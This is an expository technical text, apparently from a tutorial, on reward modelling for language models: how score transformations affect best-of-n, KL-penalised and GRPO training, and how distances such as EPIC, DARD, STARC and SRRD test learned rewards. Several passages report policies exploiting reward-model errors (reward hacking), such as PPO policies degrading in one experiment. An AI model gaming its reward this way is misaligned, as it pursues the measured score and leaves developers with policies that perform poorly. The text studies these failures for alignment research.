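Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. It returns the third of three responses whether they score 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 10. An increasing transformation of the scores never changes which response is returned. Any other change to the scores can, because with n = 2 the order of every pair can be worked out from which response is returned.

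The order also determines how often each response wins. Let F(y) be the probability that a randomly generated response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Without ties, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

a formula that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, use to study preference data. If the three responses are equally likely and n = 4, the top one wins with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 0.80, whether it scores 3 or 10.

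In the running example, taking the square root of every reward changed which action was best, because the original best action had a random outcome. A language model's response is itself the outcome, so the order of the rewards is enough to identify the best response.

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue on these grounds that a reward model only needs to preserve order. Their condition, order consistency, requires the learned reward to put any two prompt–response pairs in the same order as the true reward. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is unnecessary and that an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether a response won its comparison, can supply the scores instead. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, and the results supported the classifier as an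 alternative.

For best-of-n, order consistency is stricter than necessary, because it also compares responses to different prompts. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt can violate it without changing which response is chosen. Sun and colleagues also apply their claim to contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems. The claim holds there for a policy that only maximises the score, but standard language model training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting policy, which makes the sizes of the scores matter.

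### Training with a KL penalty

The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀. For a prompt x, it is the sum over all responses of

π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

This is 0 when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π favours responses that π₀ rarely gives. Training maximises the expected score minus λ times the divergence, where λ is the penalty weight. (Papers often call this weight β, but it corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formulas for softened policies.)

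The best policy is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the training objective, which becomes

λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π\*.

Two rewards give the same π\* exactly when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding a number b(x) to all scores for a prompt multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. Conversely, if two rewards give the same π\*, taking logarithms shows that they differ by λ(log Z₁(x) − log Z₂(x)), which depends only on the prompt.

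With a uniform starting policy and λ = 1, scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the top response a probability of 0.665, while scores of 1, 2 and 10 give it 0.9995. If the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3, the inflated score raises the average true reward from 2.58 to 3.00, but it also raises the KL divergence from 0.27 to 1.09. The developer chose λ to balance the two, and the average true reward minus λ times the KL divergence falls by 0.40.

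As with softened policies, a developer can undo a rescaling of the scores by adjusting λ, but this doesn't undo the effect of the inflated score. Raising λ to 6.15 returns the top response's probability to 0.665, but the other two responses then have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.15 instead of 0.24 and 0.09.

Sun and colleagues write that a monotonic transformation "won't affect optimization results". This is true for best-of-n, and approximately true for KL-penalised training when λ is close to 0, because the policy then almost always gives the top response. Lamparth and colleagues are right that, in general, two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies.

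Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, treat the choice of transformation as a way to improve training. Suppose raters prefer one response to a good reference response 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. People would see little difference between them, but under Bradley–Terry scores with λ = 1, training makes the second about 10 times as likely relative to the first. They propose replacing the score r with

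log σ(r − r_ref),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and r_ref is the score of the reference response. This is the logarithm of the probability that a rater prefers the response to the reference. With this change, the second response becomes only 1.01 times as likely relative to the first.

The transformation also makes training less sensitive to an inflated score. With a reference score of 2, the top response gets a probability of 0.49 when the scores are 1, 2 and 3, and 0.57 when they are 1, 2 and 10. Subtracting r_ref is essential because a shift that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect comparisons between responses to that prompt, so they can't be used to detect it. If all three scores were higher by 10, their log σ values would be almost equal without the subtraction.

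Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) to be helpful, harmless or both, at several penalty weights. The transformed scores gave better results than the raw ones, especially when the model was trained for both aims. Other models judged the responses, so these results don't show how people would rate them.

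### What preference data fix

Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons between responses to each prompt determine the reward up to an added constant for each prompt, if the raters' noise level is known. KL-penalised training tolerates exactly these shifts, so by the earlier test the data are sufficient for this use. However, the learned scale is correct only if the model's noise formula accurately describes the raters' choices.

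Many preference datasets don't have noise of this kind. A common method generates N responses, asks a judge to pick the best and pairs it with a rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues work out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data if the judge is always right and the rejected response is an independent draw from the starting policy. The learned reward is

log(probability that y wins a best-of-N draw / probability of y) + c(x).

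The learned reward model ranks responses correctly, but the gaps between its scores depend on N and on the starting policy, not on how much better one response is than another. For three equally likely responses, the learned rewards are 0, 1.10 and 1.61 when N = 2, and 0, 2.71 and 4.17 when N = 4. These values are the same whether the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 10.

These data are good enough for best-of-n but not for KL-penalised training, where the choice of N during data collection changes how far the policy moves. With the same starting policy and λ = 1, training gives the top response a probability of 0.56 if N was 2 and 0.80 if N was 4.

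In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N candidates as the chosen one, so the better of any two responses always wins when they are compared. The model can then improve its fit by widening the gaps between rewards without limit. If the rewards are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the corresponding independent-draw formula as N grows.

### Group-normalised training

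The size of the scores also affects how fast training goes. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, the gradient of the expected score with respect to response y's number is π(y | x) times the difference between y's score and the average score. Dividing all scores by 100 keeps their order but makes the gradient 100 times smaller. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training is slow when a reward model's scores vary little across a policy's responses, however accurate the reward model is.

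GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) removes this dependence on scale. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and replaces each score rᵢ with the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The table compares this with KL-penalised training for the same three responses.

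| Scores | Probability of the top response with a KL penalty, λ = 1 | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.665 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 11, 12, 13 | 0.665 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 0.99995 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 0.9995 | −0.83, −0.58, 1.41 |

*ViRA* (2026) proves that adding the same number to all the scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. No other change is sure to preserve them in groups of three or more. Each score equals the group's mean plus the group's standard deviation times the advantage, so two sets of scores with the same advantages can differ only by a shift and a positive rescaling. In the last row, the order is unchanged, but GRPO now discourages the middle response, which was neutral before. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) uses this effect deliberately, applying order-preserving,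 non-linear functions to strengthen differences between nearly tied responses.

GRPO tolerates any increasing transformation of the reward in two special cases. In a group of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so only the order matters, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. If the scores take only two values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every increasing transformation amounts to a shift and a rescaling, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

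A developer can therefore add a bonus that has almost no effect. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) describe one from their own training code in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The bonus was meant to reward judges for giving consistent verdicts when the order of two stories changed, but it doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group. Normalisation cancelled the doubling, apart from a tiny effect of the constant that prevents division by zero.

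To give some prompts more weight, a developer has to multiply their advantages after normalisation, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does. If training also has a KL penalty, this multiplication does not scale the penalty. *CorrGRPO* (2026) derives how this changes the balance between the advantages and the penalty.

Normalisation also enlarges trivial differences. Suppose eleven of twelve responses have the same score and the twelfth scores lower. *ViRA* shows that the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the gap. In a group where half the answers are wrong, a wrong answer gets only −1. If a small gap is an error in the reward model, GRPO still treats it as a strong signal. Dividing by one scale for the whole batch avoids this, but then rescaling the rewards is harmless only if it is the same for all prompts.

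### Adding rewards and comparing prompts

Suppose a safety model gives the three responses scores of 0, 0 and −5. Adding these to 1, 2 and 3 gives totals of 1, 2 and −2, so best-of-n now returns the second response. Adding them to 1, 2 and 10 gives 1, 2 and 5, so it still returns the third.

As with the courtesy reward in the parking example, the sizes of the gaps matter if the second reward can be anything. A penalty on the third response changes the choice when the penalty reaches 1 in the first case and 8 in the second. Only a shift that depends solely on the prompt leaves every such switching point unchanged.

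GRPO doesn't solve the problem if it normalises the total reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that, in that case, rescaling the separate rewards can reverse which of two responses training favours. It proposes normalising each reward before adding them, which makes the units irrelevant but also discards real differences in importance. For example, if three responses have safety scores of 0, 0 and −0.05 and total rewards of 1, 2 and 2.95, the third should win. After separate normalisation, the second wins, just as it would if the third response's safety score were −5.

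Wang and colleagues instead add their transformed scores. Suppose raters prefer response A to the reference 90% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while response B scores 45% for one and 99% for the other. The raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same total, so training on that total favours neither response. The transformed scores add up to the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in both respects. That probability is 0.81 for A and about 0.45 for B, so with λ = 1, training multiplies the probability of A relative to B by about 1.8. This calculation assumes that the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response.

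A length penalty is also a second reward. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward model's score, with four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The penalty changed the balance between length and everything else the reward model scored, including features nobody meant to change.

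Suppose a developer filters training data by keeping only responses that score above 2.5, whatever the prompt. If every score on one prompt rises by 10, all its responses pass, but best-of-n and KL-penalised training are unaffected. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't reveal this shift, so even unlimited data of this kind can't justify a common threshold.

Sun and colleagues' condition, order consistency across prompts, is the right standard for keeping a fraction of all responses, such as the top tenth. If the threshold is instead a fixed reward value, any change that moves no response across it is harmless. Comparing responses to different prompts can supply the missing information about how they rank against each other, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt.

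Another solution is to label individual responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train a model that predicts both a response's average score and how much people disagree about it. Preference data don't determine the level or scale of the scores. They therefore add two labels to each response, showing whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one, and prove that with these labels, the data determine both the average and the disagreement. The labels in their experiments came from other models, so any differences in how strictly those models judge different prompts would carry over to the reward model.

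### When the same reward models serve two uses

Fang and colleagues also tested reward models in best-of-n and PPO. One Bradley–Terry model was trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response, another was trained on majority votes, and a third predicted an average and a variance without the extra labels. All three started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A 1-billion-parameter model generated the responses, and a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, served as the true reward on 500 held-out prompts.

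The three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n. In PPO, the policy trained with the shares model held up better, while the policies trained with the other two soon got worse, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking (the policy exploiting errors in the reward model). RewardBench, a standard benchmark, would not have predicted this, since the majority-vote model was correct on 75.9% of its pairs, compared with 71.7% for the model trained on shares.

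The theory explains part of this result. A majority vote records a 60–40 split as a clear win, so the learned gaps are larger, and KL-penalised training responds to larger gaps. But the model with a variance also got worse, even though its predicted probabilities on another benchmark were almost as accurate as those of the model trained on shares. The three models may also have made different mistakes on the new responses that PPO produced, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those mistakes from the effect of scale.

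Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared the two uses on a larger scale in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. They also had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and the correlation between the models' benchmark scores and their results on these tasks was 0.87.

They then trained a policy with PPO using each of 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similar ones, about as good as a comparable model that scored 60.3. This doesn't show that the reward models were interchangeable, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each one, which would hide a late decline like the one in the previous experiment.

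An older experiment found the same difference under more controlled conditions. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different fractions of the labels reversed, and treated each as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. There was no KL penalty, so the order of responses by reward would have been enough to determine a policy trained all the way to the optimum. They suggest that best-of-n is more predictable because it is more local and stable.

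A less accurate reward model can work better even when training uses only the order of the responses. Raychev and colleagues studied generative reward models, language models that read two responses and write a verdict, either directly or after reasoning. The policies learned to write stories through online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which repeatedly samples two responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

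The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested. But the judges that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 Elo points at each policy's peak, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of the time. Even among versions of the same judge, one that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later one that was 82.3% accurate.

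The scale of the scores can't explain these reversals, because the training never used the size of a score. A likely reason is that the accuracy test used stories by people, whereas the judges compared stories by a changing policy. But the evidence for the reversal is limited. The final ratings came from a language model that also answered directly. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained with the direct judges in only 42. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not have been the cause.

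### Another policy or another kind of prompt

In theory, a reward model that is right for one KL-penalised training run is right for others with the same prompts. If two rewards lead to the same policy from one starting policy that gives every response some probability, they lead to the same policy as each other from every starting policy and at every penalty weight λ. Task-specific and task-general equivalence are therefore the same for these runs.

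In practice, a response can be so unlikely under the starting policy that its score has little effect. We can add a fourth response to the earlier three, with a true reward of 0 but a learned score of 10, and keep the others equally likely with scores of 1, 2 and 3. If the starting policy gives the fourth response with probability one in a million, training with λ = 1 raises this to only 0.2%. If the starting probability is 1%, training raises it to 96%. Best-of-16 is much less affected in the 1% case, because the response appears in only about 15% of batches.

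Malik and colleagues found that PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts came from different sources. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Changing the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap between base models, which suggests that a wrong scale was not the main cause.

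Training speed can also depend on the policy. If a policy gives the three original responses equal probability, their scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a variance of 0.67. If it gives the first response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the variance is 0.05, and training starts much more slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can therefore work well for one language model and poorly for another.

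A reward model's accuracy on one type of prompt can be a poor guide to its performance on another. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n performance on maths, whereas accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. In PPO, even accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with performance on maths. Paraphrasing the test prompts also weakened the link between accuracy and PPO results, but had less effect for best-of-n.

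For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend reusing a good reward model's training recipe rather than the finished model. A developer would apply that recipe to the base model and prompts that the new policy uses, which requires another training run. For best-of-n, an existing reward model with a high benchmark score is often a reasonable choice.

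## Measuring and testing whether a learned reward is good enough

Even a reward learned from suitable data can be poor, so researchers test it either by measuring its distance from the true reward or by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's true return. Both tests require a known true reward, so researchers mostly run them in simulations where a programmer wrote one.

A useful distance is zero whenever two rewards differ only by harmless changes, so choosing a distance also means choosing which rewards count as equivalent. Straight-line distance is a poor choice for most uses because two rewards can be close together and still rank the actions in opposite orders. In the running example, multiplying the true rewards of 2, 0, 0.6 and 0 by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two such rewards, which never differ by more than 0.04.

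### EPIC: a distance for any dynamics

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore positive scaling and potential shaping. It has two steps.

The first step removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently of each other, so the formula doesn't use the environment's dynamics. Shaping lowers the reward for every transition out of s by Φ(s), which lowers the average E[R(s, A, S′)] by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. Similarly, the term for s′ cancels the γΦ(s′) that shaping adds on arrival. The last term cancels the remaining terms in the average potential.

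The second step takes a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over it. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the doubled reward has distance 0 from the true one.

If d is the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true reward R, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of an optimal policy for the learned reward is at most

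16K‖R‖₂ · d / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if the optimal policies for the two rewards often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds under any dynamics, but it is very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions, a discount rate of 0.9 and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 400, in which case the bound multiplies ‖R‖₂ · d by 64,000. The bound implies that regret goes to 0 as the distance does, but it is rarely tight enough to certify a particular learned reward.

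The main experiment tested whether the distance predicts regret in practice. Gleave and colleagues used several methods to learn rewards for a maze in which an agent had to steer around a wall to reach a goal. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives each reward's distance, based on random exploration, and the policies' true returns, averaged over nine training runs.

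| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Numerical ratings | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations (AIRL), states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations (AIRL), states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL is Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial method. The distances, all computed in the original maze, separated the good rewards from the bad ones in both mazes.

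The result depends on which transitions the test covers. Gleave and colleagues also built a "mirage" reward, which matches the true reward except that it is higher near a state on the wrong side of the wall. Policies trained on it had returns of about −30. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 with random exploration and almost 0 with expert behaviour, because both rarely visit that state. With a mixture of the two, the distance rose to 0.40.

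### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, its averages include impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains nothing like this, so the learned reward's value for such a transition is arbitrary, but it still affects the EPIC distance.

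Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the form of EPIC's first step but draws next states from a model of the dynamics. One of its averages still includes some transitions that may be impossible, but these stay close to the transition being compared.

They compared the two distances in Reacher, a simulated robot arm.

| Source of the reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of a trained policy |
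|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ratings | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned 82.4. DARD ranked the two learned rewards correctly, though by a small margin, while EPIC ranked them incorrectly. In a second environment, where an agent had to avoid bouncing balls, one reward trained policies as well as the true reward did. Its distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD.

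DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as they do for a robot with very short time steps. Small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. Their paper gives no bound on regret.

### STARC: a distance for one set of dynamics

EPIC and DARD ignore scaling and shaping but not successor redistribution. They can therefore assign a large distance to a reward that ranks every policy correctly in the only task that matters. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that ignore all three. Computing a STARC distance takes three steps.

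1. Choose a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and compute its value function V under each reward. Then replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with E[R(s, a, S′)] − V(s) + γE[V(S′)], using the real dynamics. The result is how much better it is to take action a first than to follow the fixed policy from the start.
2. Divide each adjusted reward by its overall size, which removes the scale.
3. Measure an ordinary distance between the two results.

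Averaging over the next state removes redistribution. Shaping disappears because it lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s).

The running example shows the difference from EPIC. With a policy that picks a, b and c equally often, V(start) is (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.53, so the adjusted values of the three actions are 0.47, 0.07 and −0.53. The redistributed reward has the same expected values for a, b and c, and therefore the same adjusted values, so its distance from the original reward is exactly 0.

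To compute the EPIC distance, we assume that each reward depends only on the outcome, and we weight the four outcomes equally. The averages in EPIC's first step are then the same for every outcome, so they don't affect the correlation. The correlation between the rewards (2, 0, 0.6, 0) and (−4, 6, 0.6, 0) is −0.80, so the distance is √(1.80/2), or about 0.95. DARD gives the same distance here, although it uses the dynamics.

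The next table adds the other rewards. It halves the straight-line distance in STARC's third step to put both methods on the same scale.

| Reward | EPIC | STARC, a reaches g with probability 0.5 | STARC, a reaches g with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted by 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redistributed | 0.95 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Compressed | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Swapped | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

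EPIC's nonzero distance for the redistributed reward is a false alarm if the task will never change. The STARC distance of 0 applies only to the dynamics used to compute it, so it is falsely reassuring if the dynamics may change. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be evaluated. If there are several such environments, one can compute the distance in each and look at the largest.

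They prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also bound regret from both sides, using a broader definition of it. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that has at least as high a learned return. Let w be the most true return that any such switch could lose, and let B be the gap between the best and worst true returns. Then

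L · B · d ≤ w ≤ U · B · d,

where d is the STARC distance and L and U are positive constants for the environment. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some switch would be costly.

In the running example, B is 1, and w is 0 for the redistributed reward, 0.40 for the compressed one and 0.84 for the swapped one. The worst switch under the swapped reward starts from a policy that picks a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. This policy has a learned return of 0.6, the same as "always c", but switching to "always c" lowers the true return from 0.84 to 0.

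EPIC can't have a lower bound of this kind. In the earlier example, where the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, swapping one state-only reward for another does no harm, but EPIC can still assign them a large distance. STARC's first step turns both rewards into zero, so the distance between them is zero.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states. The distance between two rewards correlated with the regret of optimal policies at 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC. Using absolute differences instead of squared ones in the last two steps of the calculation raised STARC's correlation to 0.87. A poor choice for these steps lowered the correlation to 0.05 for a distance that used EPIC's method of removing shaping.

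In larger environments, the value function and the averages have to be estimated from samples, which adds noise. On the Reacher arm, where the unhalved distance runs from 0 to 2, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. A reward with a misleading second target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negated true reward 1.71. The order is correct, but a fixed threshold such as 0.1 would reject even the shaped copy. A tester can instead estimate the distance to a shaped copy first and use that as the zero point.

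### SRRD: a distance for patchy data

All these distances become unreliable when the sample contains few of the transitions needed to compute them. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that the sampled version of EPIC divides by the expected number of transitions, so missing transitions distort its averages and some of the shaping is not removed.

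One example uses eight states and 1,000 random potentials to show how missing transitions affect EPIC's removal of shaping. If EPIC removed the shaping completely, a given transition's adjusted reward would be the same for every potential. Its standard deviation was 0 when every transition was sampled, 2.84 when a third were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) of Nyanhongo and colleagues takes its averages mainly over states that follow one another in the sample. This alone would leave some shaping in the result, so SRRD adds four more averages whose potentials cancel it. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a bound on the shaping error that is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that the sample includes nearly all the transitions that fit the environment's normal dynamics, which may not be true of very small samples.

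Experiments on 20 × 20 grids used sampled transitions to compare a reward with a shaped copy of it. SRRD's estimated distance fell towards 0 with fewer samples than EPIC or DARD needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did hardly better than comparing the rewards without removing shaping.

The researchers also used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards with known sources. The data included video games, robot tasks and hospital records. Across 28 combinations of setting and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The gap was largest for hand-written rewards, and the researchers had deliberately added shaping to many of these. This shows that SRRD can recognise related rewards in patchy data, but identifying an agent is a different task from predicting regret.

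Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison because, they argue, computing a value function can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances are meant to avoid. The objection matters most when there are many rewards to compare. SRRD doesn't ignore redistribution, so it can't replace STARC for a reward with one fixed task.

### Choosing a distance

STARC, computed with the task's dynamics, suits a reward meant for one task. If the dynamics are unknown, EPIC is more suitable, or SRRD if the data have gaps. DARD suits a learned reward that will be used under nearly the same dynamics, although STARC has stronger guarantees in that case if a value function is practical to compute.

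None of the four is right for every use. All four ignore scale, so they miss the harm done by doubling a reward that will be added to other rewards. In that case, the tester has to skip the step that removes scale and compare the adjusted rewards in their original units. All four are also too strict for a user who needs only the optimal policy, because they give the swapped reward a positive distance even though an agent that fully optimises it loses nothing. For that user, it is better to measure regret directly.

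Gleave and colleagues suggest that when there is no true reward to compare with, one can compare reward models learned from different data or by different methods, reasoning that a large group of similar models is more likely to be right. But models learned from the same kind of data can lack the same information. A hundred models trained only on demonstrations from the original running example could agree and all be wrong about g and h.

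### Training a fresh policy

The most direct test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch and measure that policy's return under the true reward. The policy has to be new because many methods train a policy and a reward together, so the reward only has to be accurate for the behaviour that policy produces as it improves.

The policy trained alongside a learned reward can perform well even when the reward is not good enough to train a new one, as happened with AIRL. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. Fresh policies trained on the finished rewards in the same maze had returns of −27.3 and −30.7, so the rewards failed even the task-specific standard.

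McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this failure in rewards learned from comparisons. In their main test, a simulated "half-cheetah" learned to run. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each.

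More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between clips of good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore learned little about the poor and mediocre behaviour that a new policy goes through first. They didn't find the same trend in a small grid environment.

In that grid, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policies rarely left the room, so the data covered little of the rest of the grid, and a single neural network sometimes assigned very high rewards there. Some fresh policies pursued those rewards and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, the falsely high rewards shrank and every fresh policy did at least as well as the original one. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies,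 so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

These experiments used simulated raters and simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale. Later tests by Malik and colleagues with different base models showed that reward models for language models can also fail with a new policy.

A fresh policy can also fail because the training algorithm is weak. To rule this out, the tester should train another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and settings. If that policy also does badly, the test shows little about the learned reward. The tester needs to repeat each training run several times, because results can vary a lot between runs.

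### Changing the environment

A reward that passes this test may still depend on the original dynamics. The redistributed reward, for example, would always pass. The next step is to change the environment, train new policies on the same frozen reward, and compare their regret with the regret in the original environment.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, describe a learned reward that closely matched the true reward on transitions from its training environment, a small grid. They examined which parts of the image affected the learned reward's output and conjectured that it was computing something different from the true reward. In a changed environment, the two rewards did differ greatly. An agent that optimised the learned reward there would have gone to an object that destroys the goal and earned a true return of 0.

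In the running example, the compressed and swapped rewards fail only when a is no longer the best action. Testers should therefore look for realistic changes that alter the best behaviour, such as blocking the agent's usual route. They should also test both ends of the range in which the reward has to work. Villin and colleagues' experiments with unseen environments suggest that such failures are common.

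Comparing the distances with the training test results helps identify the fault. In the table, "original" and "changed" refer to the environment where a fresh policy trains.

| Fault in the learned reward | Distances | Regret, original | Regret, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scale differs | 0 | None | None, unless someone adds another reward |
| Shaping for the wrong discount rate | 0 if computed with the rate used for shaping, positive with the agent's rate | Possible | Possible |
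| Redistribution | STARC 0 with the original dynamics, EPIC positive | None | Possible |
| Right best action, wrong order below it | Positive | None if training reaches the optimum | Likely if the best action changes |
| Errors away from the training data | Small with expert transitions, larger with broad coverage | Likely, even if the original policy did well | Likely |
| Arbitrary values for impossible transitions | EPIC can be large, STARC 0 | None | Possible if those transitions can now happen |
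| None, but the training algorithm is weak | 0 | Present, and also with the true reward | Present, and also with the true reward |
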